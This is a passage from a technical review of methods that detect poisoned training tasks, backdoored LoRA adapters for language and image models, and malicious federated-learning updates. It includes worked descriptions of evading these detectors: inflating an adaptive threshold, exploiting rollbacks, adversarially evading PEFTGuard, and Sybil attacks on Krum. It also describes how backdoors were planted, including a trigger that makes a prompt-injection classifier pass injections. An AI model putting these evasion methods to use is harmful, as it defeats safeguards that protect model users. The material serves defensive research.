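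The one-weight example is an exact special case. With Q = H = 1, training moves the weight halfway, A is ¼, and B is ½. Their inverses are 4 and 2, and multiplying each by 1 − ½ gives 2 and 1.

A stronger penalty changes the multipliers but not the score. With H = 3, each task moves the weight only a quarter of the way, so the poisoned task moves it from 1 to 3 and the next clean task moves it back to 2.5. The multipliers become 4 and 3, and the scores are 4 × 2 − 0 = 8 and 4 × (−0.5) − 3 × 2 = −8, as before. In this idealized setting, a threshold on the score can stay the same when the penalty strength changes, but a limit on the length of updates or activation shifts would probably have to change.

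With many weights, the score includes movement only in directions that both tasks' data constrain at least slightly. It excludes movement in a direction that only one task constrains, because there is nothing to compare it with. Poison confined to such directions would therefore not raise the score.

For nonlinear models, the cancellation is approximate. Hu and Duan write the quantity whose length is taken as a sum of four terms: one for the difference between the two tasks' clean optima, one for the poison in each task, and a remainder. The remainder depends on the squared size of the attack and on the squared distance between the trained weights and each task's optimum. The formula is therefore most accurate for small attacks, although a large attack would presumably still produce a large score.

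### The threshold and the way back

The algorithm flags a score that exceeds a chosen multiple of the average of the most recent scores. It then restores the weights and the penalty from two tasks earlier. This discards the updates from both suspect tasks, so it also removes the update from a clean task whenever only one is poisoned.

Using recent scores as the baseline lets the threshold adapt to the tasks, but it also lets an attacker raise the threshold. Suppose clean scores are around 1 and the threshold is 2.5 times the average of the last five. An attack that scores 20 would be flagged. But if the algorithm includes that score in the average, as the published pseudocode appears to, the next threshold is 2.5 × 4.8 = 12, and an attack scoring 11 would pass. A trainer could prevent this by leaving flagged scores out of the average.

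A run of similar attacks exposes a second weakness. After a rollback, the algorithm no longer has two earlier sets of weights, so as written it computes no score for the next task. In the one-weight example, suppose three poisoned tasks arrive in a row and the threshold stays below 8:

1. The first moves the weight from 1 to 5 and scores 8, so the algorithm restores the weight to 1.
2. The second moves it to 5 again and receives no score.
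3. The third moves it to 7 and scores 2 × 2 − 4 = 0, because it agrees with the second.
4. A clean task moves it to 4 and scores −8, so the algorithm restores the weight from two tasks earlier, which is 5.

The last alarm discards the third attack along with a clean task, but it brings back the damage from the second attack. Keeping an older set of weights after each alarm would help, but it would require more storage.

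For a model with p weights, the full method stores 3p² + 2p numbers, which is already a problem for a linear classifier. The one in the CIFAR-100 experiment has 768 inputs and 100 outputs, or 76,800 weights without bias terms, so the full method would need to store about 17.7 billion numbers. Hu and Duan suggest approximating the matrices by their diagonals, which makes storage proportional to p. When the curvature and penalty matrices are diagonal, the method applies the one-weight formula to each weight separately and takes the length of the resulting vector. This takes little computation, but it ignores interactions between weights, so some of the earlier history may remain in the score.

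### What the guarantees cover

Hu and Duan prove a bound on false alarms and a convergence theorem for linear regression. In their setting, the same true weights generate the labels of every clean task, with random noise added. The attacker changes only the labels.

The false-alarm result replaces the average of recent scores with a calculated threshold. If sₜ is the root-mean-square score that noise alone would produce for two clean tasks, the threshold is

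sₜ √(T/ε)

where T is the number of tasks. With probability at least 1 − ε, no pair of clean tasks exceeds this threshold anywhere in the sequence. The trainer must know how noisy the labels are in order to compute it.

The guarantee holds for any noise distribution, so the threshold is very high. For 100 tasks and a 5% chance of any false alarm, it is √2000 (about 45) times the typical clean score. The experiments instead use a threshold of 2.5 times a recent average, which the guarantee does not cover. If extreme noise is rare enough, a lower threshold works, and its square grows only with the logarithm of the number of tasks.

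The convergence theorem concerns the final weights. It assumes a fixed number K of poisoned tasks, however long the sequence becomes, and the calculated threshold. It also requires that every direction in the weights receive information from a fixed share of the tasks. The penalty must be the one that Zhao and colleagues found to be optimal without attacks, which Hu and Duan describe as equivalent to EWC. Under these conditions, the expected squared distance from the true weights shrinks at least as fast as

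K² / (εT)

This penalty grows stronger with every task, so the final model is close to an average over all tasks, with each task weighted by about 1/T. The squared size of an undetected attack can be proportional to T/ε, and multiplying by the squared weight, 1/T², gives 1/(εT). The factor K² covers the worst case, in which all the attacks push the model in the same direction.

Averaging across tasks removes much of an attack's effect, even with no detector. If one task in 100 has an optimum of 9 instead of 1, the average is off by only 0.08. The effect of a fixed-size attack on a fixed number of tasks shrinks toward zero as the sequence grows. Within this theory, the detector is necessary only against attacks whose size grows at least in proportion to the length of the sequence. The bound is also weak for short sequences. With 10 attacks in 100 tasks, K²/T is 1, and reducing it to 0.01 with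 the same 10 attacks would take 10,000 tasks.

Hu and Duan's proof limits the size of undetected attacks by assuming that the attacker does not know the next task's inputs and must escape detection whatever they are. An attacker willing to risk detection could try a larger attack and hope that the next task has little in common with the poisoned one. The proof also considers the effect of a single poisoned task on the score and does not cover neighboring attacks that cancel each other.

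### When attacks are too frequent

Hu and Duan classify attacks by frequency, size and whether they shift the data's average. An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned tasks grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. It is unbounded if the squared size permitted for each attack grows at least in proportion to that length. Their results are:

| Frequency | Size | Average shifted? | Result |
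|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Yes | No guarantee of convergence |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | No guarantee of convergence |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | Convergence with task-to-task verification |
| Frequent | Bounded | No | Convergence with a redesigned penalty |

The redesigned penalty in the last row makes the model less sensitive in the directions where added noise would do the most harm. It accepts every task and does not detect poisoned ones.

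The proof for frequent shifted attacks needs only a model with one weight. After each task, the new weight is a mixture of the old weight and the current task's data, in proportions set by the penalty. Suppose the true value is 1 and the attacker shifts every task's data by 8. Every sequence of penalties leads to at least one of two bad outcomes. If the trainer keeps mixing in enough new data, the initial weight's influence fades to zero and the expected weight approaches 9. If the trainer uses large penalties to prevent this, some of the model's initial error remains forever, even without an attack.

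The attacker in this proof poisons every task. The data then look exactly like honest data with a true value of 9, so no method could tell the difference. This rules out a guarantee against all frequent attacks, but it does not show that detection is impossible for every smaller share of poisoned tasks.

If the attacker poisons a random 10% of tasks, penalties fixed in advance still fail, because the expected weight approaches 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. But a detector can respond to the data. Hu and Duan treat rejecting a task as an infinitely strong penalty. Their counterexample does not rule out a defender who knows that most tasks are honest and share the same optimum, and who could therefore follow the majority.

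When attacks are frequent and only add noise, averaging over a mixture of T independent tasks can reduce the variance of the noise by a factor of T at most. If the attacker's variance also grows in proportion to T, the error never goes to zero.

Earlier research on data streams, where honest data can also change over time, faced the same difficulty. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) points out that an example that looks adversarial may be a valid one from the changed distribution.

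### One dataset in a hundred slices

Hu and Duan tested the detector on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10. They shuffled each dataset's 50,000 training images and split them into 100 tasks of 500, then poisoned 10 tasks chosen at random. For CIFAR-100, they froze a pretrained vision transformer and trained only a linear classifier on the 768 numbers it produces for each image. For CIFAR-10, they trained a small convolutional network from scratch.

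Hu and Duan report that the detector identified all ten attacks on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with the detector stayed close to that of a model trained without attacks, while EWC alone learned more slowly. iCaRL, a replay method that stored five images per class here, also learned more slowly but did better than EWC. Hu and Duan attribute iCaRL's advantage over EWC to the clean stored images, which keep the model from moving all the way in the attacker's direction. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 did not clearly show when the attacks occurred, whereas the scores had prominent peaks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was less stable under attack.

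A method that detects all ten attacks could still have a true recall of 69%, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. Hu and Duan drew the poisoned positions once for each dataset and used them for every method, so each result comes from a single set of ten. They give no false alarm rate in the text, though it matters as much as recall when 90 of the 100 tasks are clean.

The attack on CIFAR-100 was also crude. It added 10 to each of the 768 feature values for every training image in a poisoned task, which moved each image's feature vector by 10 × √768, or about 277. Features from such networks typically have values of a few units at most, so comparing the average features of successive tasks would probably have exposed the attack without examining any weights. Hu and Duan do not compare their detector with such a check or give the strength of the CIFAR-10 attack.

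The experiments depart from the theory in several ways. The CIFAR-100 attack changes the inputs, while the theorem covers only changes to labels. The score also relies on training reaching the minimum of the loss plus penalty, but the linear classifier got only about 40 optimizer steps per task, which at the learning rate used can move a weight by roughly 0.004 at most. The detector evidently works even when some of its assumptions are violated, at least against an attack this strong.

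The algorithm also rolls back further than the appendix describes, to the weights from two tasks earlier rather than those from before the current task. The shorter rollback preserves a clean previous task if the poisoned task is flagged immediately, but it leaves the poisoned update in the model if the score rises only at the next task.

### When tasks bring new classes

Random slices of one dataset are the easiest case for this detector. Every slice contains roughly the same mixture of classes, so the clean tasks should have similar optima and low scores. In class-incremental learning, the difference between clean optima is no longer small.

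A threshold based on recent scores can allow for differences between clean tasks only by becoming less sensitive to poisoned ones. In the one-weight example, suppose the optima of neighboring clean tasks typically differ by 4. A threshold of 2.5 times the average score is then 10, so a poisoned task whose optimum lies 8 away from the previous task's goes undetected. If most tasks resemble each other and one clean task does not, that task causes a false alarm.

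Hu and Duan justify the assumption of nearby optima partly by research on "lazy" training, in which a network's internal features barely change and the network behaves almost like a linear model. The features are fixed in a frozen network with a trainable linear classifier, but they may change substantially in a network trained from scratch. Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, varied how strongly networks learn new features and trained them on CIFAR-10 split into successive tasks. Forgetting stayed low up to a certain level of feature learning, where the networks were effectively lazy, and rose sharply beyond that level.

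Graldi and colleagues also found that strong feature learning helps only when tasks are very similar, and that earlier theories of forgetting in lazy networks do not extend to networks that learn features. Longer training and higher learning rates moved networks further from the lazy regime. The success on CIFAR-10 therefore may not carry over to a network trained for longer on less similar tasks.

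New classes can disrupt a model even when the data is clean and the model replays old examples. *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning* (Caccia, Aljundi and colleagues, 2022) studies models that are trained on a single pass through a stream of data and must distinguish new classes from old ones. The network's representations of new classes are initially close to those of old classes. Training to separate them produces large gradients, which sharply shift the representations of the old classes within a few steps.

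The size of the disruption depended on the training loss as well as the data. When Caccia and colleagues changed the loss so that incoming images were at first compared only with other new classes, the old representations moved much less, and accuracy improved by 36% on average relative to standard replay. They measured representations rather than task-to-task scores, but the result suggests that a trainer could make clean tasks look less suspicious by choosing a loss that disturbs old representations less.

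Distance between weights is an imperfect guide to harm. In an experiment in *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning* (2020), a model that had learned five tasks in sequence had weights closer to the first task's solution than those of a model trained on all five jointly. Yet only the sequential model did poorly on the first task.

Some theory already allows for tasks without a common optimum. *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (2026) analyzes noisy tasks generated by several different sets of true weights and derives the best strength for an L2 penalty, but it does not deal with poisoning. Extending the false-alarm guarantee to such tasks would require a limit on how far the optima of honest tasks can differ, and a poisoned task whose optimum stayed within that limit would look honest.

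Short sequences raise a further problem. The experiments on single-task poisoning used five or six tasks, each with new classes. At the third task of such a sequence, the algorithm has only one earlier score for its average, and that score comes from comparing updates for two different sets of classes. Hu and Duan did not test their detector under these conditions or against blurred images.

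## Screening LoRA adapters by their weights alone

Most research on finding poison in weights concerns shared LoRA adapters, not task sequences. Users download adapters from public collections such as the Hugging Face Hub and attach them to their own copy of a model. A defender who screens these adapters has their weights but usually lacks the training data and doesn't know the trigger. Because an adapter is a compressed task vector, a test that detects poisoned adapters might also detect poisoned tasks.

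This defender has one advantage over a trainer in a task sequence because the base model is fixed and public. The defender can train hundreds of clean and poisoned adapters on it and learn how the two groups differ.

### Twenty numbers for each adapter

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduce each adapter to 20 numbers. Their detector looks at one layer of a language model, the 21st, and at the four matrices in that layer's attention block: the query, key, value and output projections. For each matrix, it rebuilds the adapter's weight change BA and computes five statistics. If the singular values are σ₁, σ₂, …, σᵣ, from largest to smallest, and πⱼ is the share of σⱼ in their sum, the statistics are:

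| Statistic | Definition |
|---|---|
| Largest singular value | σ₁ |
| Norm | √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σᵣ²), which is the length of the weight change |
| Concentration | σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ) |
| Entropy | −Σⱼ πⱼ ln πⱼ |
| Kurtosis | The average fourth power of the entries' deviations from their mean, divided by their squared variance |

Two small sets of singular values show how the first four behave:

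| Singular values | Largest | Norm | Concentration | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 10 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| 9, 3, 3, 1 | 9 | 10 | 0.56 | 1.12 |

In the second row, the shares are 9/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 1/16, so the concentration is 9/16 and the entropy is

−(9/16 · ln 9/16 + 2 · 3/16 · ln 3/16 + 1/16 · ln 1/16) ≈ 1.12

Entropy is highest when all the singular values are equal and falls to zero when only one is nonzero. The two weight changes have the same norm, but the second acts mainly along one direction. Doubling every singular value doubles the largest value and the norm but leaves the concentration and entropy unchanged.

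Kurtosis measures whether a few entries of the matrix are much larger than the rest. Numbers drawn from a bell curve have a kurtosis of 3. If 98 of 100 entries are zero and the other two are 1 and −1, the kurtosis is 50. Like concentration and entropy, kurtosis does not depend on the overall size of the change.

The detector rescales each of the 20 numbers to a common range and combines them by logistic regression. The regression multiplies each number by a learned coefficient, adds the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. An adapter counts as poisoned if its score reaches a threshold, which Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues set using adapters they had not used to fit the regression. If the scores of the clean and poisoned adapters do not overlap, the threshold lies a quarter of the way from the highest clean score to the lowest poisoned one.

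### Perfect scores on familiar attacks

The experiments covered three language models with two to three billion weights each, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each model had 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for calibration, and another 50 of each for testing. The clean adapters were trained on eight public datasets for tasks such as following instructions, solving mathematical problems and writing code. Half of the poisoned adapters had the rare token "cf" as their trigger, and half had the phrase "Important update:". The poisoning rate was between 1% and 5%.

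The detectors, one for each model, classified every test adapter correctly. But a detector that flags 6% of clean adapters would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none in a sample of 50. At that rate, it would raise 6,000 false alarms in a public collection with 100,000 clean adapters. Pooling the results for the three models lowers the highest plausible false alarm rate to about 2%, but this treats three separate detectors as one.

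The test adapters also closely resembled those used for calibration. The poisoned ones had the same triggers and range of poisoning rates, and the clean ones came from four of the same eight datasets. The experiment therefore measures how well the detectors recognize new adapters similar to the calibration set, and does not test them on new attacks or tasks.

No single statistic separated the groups perfectly. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC) for each, averaged over the four matrices. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter ranks above a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

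| Statistic | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | 0.570 | 0.597 | 0.606 |
| Largest singular value | 0.619 | 0.651 | 0.639 |
| Concentration | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.832 |
| Entropy | 0.823 | 0.748 | 0.820 |
| Kurtosis | 0.786 | 0.979 | 0.831 |

The norm is the weakest statistic in every model, and the best one varies by model. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues describe backdoored updates as more concentrated and lower in entropy. But they scored each statistic in whichever direction worked better, because the direction can change between models, so the table does not establish that all three follow this pattern. With this many adapters, a useless statistic scored the same way would average about 0.53, not much below the norm's 0.57 for Gemma.

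The choice of layer mattered more than the adapter's rank. On a combined measure of how well the two groups separated, layer 21 scored 0.79, layer 3 scored 0.27, and layer 9 scored 0.07. At layer 21, scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.79 depending on the rank. The description of the experiments suggests that each adapter changed only the layer under inspection. If so, the whole backdoor had to fit into the matrices that the detector examines, whereas many public adapters change dozens of layers.

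### When the norm is enough

Lelle (2026) reports nearly the opposite result in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. Norms separated clean from poisoned adapters, while most measures of concentration performed poorly. The adapters turn Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, into a classifier of prompt injections, which are prompts that try to override a system's instructions. To plant the backdoor, Lelle put the trigger phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front of injection prompts, labeled them benign and added them to 546 clean examples. With 25 such additions, the classifier labeled every injection prompt in the test set benign if it began with the trigger, while its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 96%.

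Each adapter changes 196 matrices, seven in each of 28 layers. For each matrix, Lelle divided the norm of the weight change by the square root of the number of entries, which gives the typical size of an entry. The standard deviation of these 196 sizes was higher in all 30 poisoned adapters than in any clean one. The poisoned adapters included some trained on only 15 poisoned examples, whose backdoors worked less than a third of the time on average.

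However, the comparison included only four clean adapters. Lelle set the threshold at the highest clean value, so none of those four could cause a false alarm. If clean adapters differ only by random variation, a fifth clean adapter would have a one-in-five chance of exceeding the threshold. In units of 0.0001, the clean values ran from 1.024 to 1.052 and the poisoned values from 1.062 to 1.119. The gap between the groups is therefore about a third of the range of the clean values, although Lelle describes it as about ten times as large.

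Lelle repeated the comparison on two other models, with these AUCs:

| | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and poisoned adapters | 4 and 30 | 4 and 19 | 3 and 3 |
| Standard deviation of entry sizes | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.556 |
| Average entry size | 0.983 | 0.684 | 1.000 |
| Average entropy in the MLP matrices | 0.917 | 0.658 | 0.778 |

On the 7B model, the best of the 19 statistics that Lelle tried reached only 0.697 because of random variation between training runs. Poison raised the standard deviation of entry sizes by about four times the normal variation among clean adapters in the smaller model, but by only about a quarter of that variation in the larger one. Yet the larger model was easier to attack. Ten poisoned examples gave an average attack success rate of 85% on it, compared with 2% for a single adapter on the smaller model.

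Fixing the random seed would remove much of this variation, but not all. With seed 1 on the 7B model, the statistic was 6.00 × 10⁻⁵ for ten poisoned examples and 5.80 × 10⁻⁵ for fifteen, so more poison did not always raise it.

The perfect result for Llama is weak evidence. With only three adapters in each group, an uninformative statistic has a one-in-ten chance of separating them completely in one direction or the other. Lelle also tested several statistics, which makes it more likely that at least one would separate the groups by chance.

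Thresholds also depended on the adapter's rank. The threshold set on rank-16 adapters missed every backdoor at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. A defender can read the rank from the adapter's files, so detection is still possible with a threshold calibrated separately for each rank.

### Why the two studies disagree about norms

The most likely explanation is a difference in how varied the clean adapters were. Lelle's clean adapters all learned the same task from the same examples for 200 steps, so a small change in norm was visible. Poisoning raised the average norm by 2% to 3% in the MLP matrices, which process each word separately, and by 0.4% to 1.4% in the attention matrices. The clean adapters in the three-model benchmark learned from eight datasets, which could easily produce larger differences in norm. Statistics that ignore overall size would be less affected by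 these differences.

Where the norm was measured may also have contributed. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues measured only attention matrices in one layer. The norm changed less in attention matrices in Lelle's experiments, and a single layer gives a noisier measurement than an average over 28. But this cannot be the whole explanation, since the average attention norm still reached an AUC of 0.900 on Qwen 1.5B.

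The matrices whose norms change most are not necessarily the ones a backdoor depends on most. Lelle ran a poisoned adapter while replacing the outputs of selected matrices, four layers at a time, with those of a clean adapter. Replacing the outputs of the matrices whose norm had grown most lowered the attack success rate from 73% to 10%. Replacing those of another MLP matrix, whose norm had grown less, lowered it to 3%. Replacing those of the attention value matrices never lowered it below 47%.

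The studies agree more about concentration than Lelle suggests. Entropy in the MLP matrices had an AUC of 0.917 and was lower in the poisoned adapters, as expected if a backdoor concentrates the weight change in a few directions. Lelle rejects that idea, and the simplest measures of concentration had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64.

Lelle's clean and poisoned adapters had the same training settings and number of steps, so different training settings cannot explain the separation between them. Such differences are harder to rule out for the 20-number detector. The benchmark's description lists the datasets used for the clean adapters, but gives only the triggers and poisoning rates for the poisoned ones. If the poisoned adapters came from fewer datasets, the detector could partly be picking up on those datasets.

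The attacker's chosen response may also help explain the detector's success, since it was apparently always a version of the word "HACKED". One fixed response is especially simple to learn and might produce a more concentrated update than a backdoor that inserts different errors into different programs. When Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues translated the main direction of Llama's output projection into words, versions of "HACK" appeared near the top of the list in adapters with 5% poisoning. At 1%, they were almost always absent from the top 20, yet the detector still caught every poisoned test adapter. The presence of the response among the top words therefore cannot explain all of the detector's success. A more decisive test would train clean and poisoned adapters in pairs, with the same dataset and seed, and vary the response.

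### Attacks that the classifier has not seen

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) uses the full weight changes instead of summary statistics. It stacks the changes to the query and value matrices from every layer, like the color channels of an image, and trains a small neural network to classify the result. For Llama-2-7B, the input is 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 entries. The paper's benchmark, PADBench, has 13,300 adapters with different base models, datasets, attacks and adapter types.

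When the training and test adapters came from the same attack, detection accuracy was 98% to 100% for Llama-2-7B and 99.7% for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with a white square as the trigger. In one language-model test, a hundred training adapters were enough for 97% accuracy.

The results for unfamiliar attacks were much worse. Sun and colleagues compared four ways of marking the poisoned text: a fixed sentence, a rare word, an unusual sentence structure, and a biblical writing style. They trained classifiers on one attack at a time and then on three together. Guessing would give 50%, and the accuracies in per cent were:

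| Attack left out of training | Best classifier trained on one other attack | Classifier trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 61.3 | 93.0 |
| Rare word | 56.7 | 90.0 |
| Sentence structure | 54.3 | 91.0 |
| Writing style | 95.3 | 95.0 |

The classifiers in the last column also used a different training loss and averaged the weights of three networks, so the variety of attacks may not explain all of the improvement. Also, all four attacks are backdoors with text triggers.

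Some failures came from a badly placed threshold. A classifier trained on the fixed-sentence attack correctly classified only 64.3% of adapters from the writing-style attack, but its AUC was 0.965, meaning it gave most poisoned adapters higher scores than most clean ones. To correct the threshold, a defender would need examples of the new attack or a reliable sample of clean adapters trained in the same way.

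A classifier trained on ordinary LoRA adapters had an AUC of 0.000 on adapters from AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training. Its scores still separated clean adapters from poisoned ones, but in the wrong order, with every clean adapter rated more suspicious than every poisoned one. A classifier trained directly on AdaLoRA adapters had perfect accuracy.

An attacker with the same training data can also build a copy of the classifier and adjust the adapter to evade it. In tests by Sun and colleagues, one such attack escaped detection 86.8% of the time and left accuracy on clean inputs practically unchanged at 97.0%. The backdoor's success rate fell from almost 100% to 57%. Sun and colleagues conclude that evasion seriously damages the adapter, but an attacker might still find a 57% success rate acceptable.

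### Looking for a known direction

All the statistics in the 20-number detector discard the direction of the weight change. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) show how much information that direction can contain in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*. Working at the UK AI Security Institute, they aimed to identify, without generating any images, adapters that help produce child sexual abuse material. Instead of training harmful adapters, they used harmless substitutes, such as the apparent age of computer-generated faces.

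They start from a simplified weight change that responds to one cue:

ΔW = γ w aᵀ, so an input x produces the extra output γ (a · x) w

The vector a determines which inputs activate the change, w is the direction the change adds to the layer's output, and γ sets the strength. If an attacker changes the trigger, a changes but w can stay the same. In this simple case, w is the first left singular vector of ΔW, up to length and sign. For real adapters, Africa and colleagues compute this vector for each relevant matrix and train an ordinary classifier on the combined vectors.

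Comparing only the output directions also helps with adapters whose weight changes are perpendicular only because their seeds differ. Suppose two changes have the same output direction w but perpendicular input directions a₁ and a₂. The cosine similarity between the changes is the cosine between their output directions times the cosine between their input directions, or 1 × 0 = 0. The cosine similarity between the output directions alone is 1.

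The classifier was tested on 957 adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, each trained on one of seven kinds of subject. Its average AUC for identifying the subject was 0.979 using the main output direction, 0.959 using the singular values and 0.850 using the norms. Each adapter had a randomly chosen rank, learning rate and optimizer, and attempts to recover these settings from the directions did no better than chance. The settings therefore do not explain the result. The studies of language-model backdoors lack this check.

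Recognizing an adapter's subject is easier than detecting a small amount of poison, but some tests came closer to the harder problem. When faces made up 5% to 10% of the training data of adapters for other subjects, the researchers could detect them with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.88. They also trained 60 adapters to produce faces of a certain age group only in response to a trigger. They could still identify the age group from the directions with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 1.00 for adapters trained to produce such faces without a trigger.

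The classifier had to be trained on labeled examples of the kind of adapter it was meant to detect. When Africa and colleagues instead looked for adapters that were unlike the others, they could detect the texture adapters (AUC 0.96) and scene adapters (0.92), but they did no better than chance on the age adapters that mattered for safety (0.49).

A simpler test would measure the cosine between a suspect update's output direction and one fixed direction from a known attack. In a layer with 4,096 outputs, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any fixed one. Even 0.1 would therefore stand out from chance, but real updates are not random, and clean tasks may share directions with the attack. None of these studies reports such a test for poisoned data. *Watch the Weights* monitors the main directions of a weight change, but it compares them with the model's activations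 as prompts arrive. It flags a prompt whose cosine similarities fall outside the range seen so far, then widens the range.

### What a task sequence would require

These screens would be easiest to apply if the trainer kept the base model frozen and trained a separate adapter for each task, because all the adapters would then share the same base weights, as in the experiments. If the trainer instead merges each adapter into the model before the next task, the base changes every time. Africa and colleagues list repeated fine-tuning as a condition they did not test. Lelle's results on different models suggest that thresholds can fail when the base model changes, although training on one task changes a model far less than replacing it with a different model.

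Recalibrating before each task would require training many more adapters. The 20-number detector used 500 adapters for each base model, and PEFTGuard's smallest training set had 100. At 100 calibration adapters per task, ten tasks would require 1,000 extra training runs. The trainer would also need trustworthy data in which to plant known attacks, though public datasets might work.

The trainer has the advantage of controlling the training recipe, whereas Africa and colleagues found detailed training records for only about a fifth of 63,288 public image adapters. Lelle suggests comparing each adapter with clean ones from the same base model, which might recover some of the signal lost on the 7B model.

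Without adapters, the trainer can compute singular values from the sequential update. A full weight matrix may have thousands of them, which changes the scale of some statistics. For example, the concentration is 0.063 with 16 equal singular values and 0.0002 with 4,096. The trainer would have to keep the same number for every task or recalibrate.

The largest gap in the evidence is that the 20-number detector was tested only on datasets already used to build it, whereas every task in a continual learning sequence is new. None of these studies tested single-task poisoning either. A task with blurred images and correct labels has no rare trigger paired with a fixed response, so there is less reason to expect one strong extra direction in its update.

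To address both problems, researchers could train a clean and a poisoned version of the task at each stage of a sequence, starting from the same weights and using the same seed and number of steps. They would fit the detector on some tasks and attacks, then test it on others, including the uniform and bait attacks.

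## Comparing an update with those of other contributors

The adapter screens needed clean adapters trained for the purpose, whereas federated learning produces updates to compare as a by-product of training. In each round, a server sends the current weights w of a shared model to many participants, such as phones or hospitals. Participant i trains the model on its own data, reaches weights wᵢ, and sends back only the update gᵢ = wᵢ − w. The server then combines the updates into one change to the shared model. The standard rule is an average that counts participants with more data more heavily. Each update has the form of a task vector, and all the updates in a round start from the same weights.

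The server never sees the data, so it has to judge participants by their updates. Eight years before the activation-shift detector for task sequences, *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that averaging the updates gives no protection, because one malicious participant who knows the other updates can make the average equal any vector.

### Three ways to judge an update

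Blanchard and colleagues proposed a rule called Krum, which keeps the update closest to its neighbors. If there are n participants and the server expects at most f of them to be malicious, the score of update i is

sᵢ = Σⱼ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates closest to gᵢ

The server applies the update with the lowest score and discards the others. The score excludes distant updates because a few extreme ones could otherwise shift the center of the group and make the server more likely to choose a malicious update.

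Krum's guarantee requires n, the number of participants, to be greater than 2f + 2, where f is the number of malicious participants. It also assumes that honest updates are independent samples from one distribution and that their noise is small compared with the length of the true gradient. For five participants, one of them malicious, the published formula limits the noise to about 24% of that length. In the CLIP task vectors that differed only by seed, the random part was about 90% as long as the shared part, but those vectors came from whole training runs instead of single steps.

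Krum is less effective against an attacker who joins under many names, because the malicious updates then have each other as close neighbors. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) showed that such an attacker may need only two identities. In its experiment, ten honest participants each held the images of one digit, and two malicious ones held 1s labeled as 7s. The final model classified 96.2% of 1s as 7s.

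Their defense, FoolsGold, distrusts updates that are too alike:

1. Add up each participant's updates so far, and compute the cosine similarity cᵢⱼ between every two sums. Let vᵢ be participant i's highest similarity to anyone.
2. If vⱼ is greater than vᵢ, multiply cᵢⱼ by vᵢ/vⱼ. This protects an honest participant who happens to resemble a malicious one.
3. Give participant i the weight aᵢ = 1 − maxⱼ cᵢⱼ, then divide all the weights by the largest.
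4. Replace each weight by ln(aᵢ / (1 − aᵢ)) + 0.5, cut off at 0 and 1, which pushes high weights toward 1 and low ones toward 0.

The server multiplies each update by its weight and adds the results. For deep networks, Fung and colleagues compare only the final layer.

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server a small clean dataset of its own, typically 100 examples. In every round, the server trains on this data from the same starting weights and obtains a trusted update g₀. Each participant's trust score is

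TSᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀))

An update at more than a right angle to the trusted one therefore counts for nothing. The server rescales the others to the length of g₀, so that nobody gains influence by sending a long update, and averages them in proportion to their trust scores:

combined update = Σᵢ TSᵢ (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) gᵢ / Σᵢ TSᵢ

### One round with five updates

Suppose participants A, B and C are honest, C has unusual data, and D and E are one attacker under two names. The server assumes f = 1 and has a trusted update of (2, 2). This is the first round, so FoolsGold has no earlier updates to add.

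| Participant | Update | Krum score | FoolsGold weight | FLTrust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 33 | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| B | (1, 3) | 33 | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| C | (3, −4) | 54 | 1 | 0 |
| D | (−2, −1) | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| E | (−2, −2) | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its two nearest updates. D has the lowest score, 26, because its squared distances are 1 to E and 25 to B, so the server applies a malicious update. Krum's guarantee does not cover this case because it requires at least seven participants when two are malicious. A variant called Multi-Krum removes the f updates with the highest scores and averages the rest. Here it would remove the update from C, who is honest, and the remaining updates would almost cancel out, with an average of (0, 0.25).

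FoolsGold gives D and E no weight because their cosine similarity is 0.95. But A and B also have a cosine similarity of 0.6, so they lose more than half their weight. The unusual participant C then dominates the result, (4.7, −2.3).

FLTrust also rejects the attacker's update, but it rejects C's as well, because C's is at 98° to the trusted one. The combined update is (1.8, 1.8), whereas the average of the three honest updates is (2.3, 0).

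### Honest participants with unusual data

Participant C's problem is common in practice. Fung and colleagues found that Multi-Krum removed honest participants when their data differed, because their updates varied more than the attacker's. FoolsGold handles such differences better. With five malicious participants and ten honest ones, it kept the attack success rate below 1% on digits and faces, whether or not the honest participants had similar data. However, it was weakest against a single attacker, who has no accomplice sending similar updates, and in one such test on network traffic it penalized an honest participant instead.

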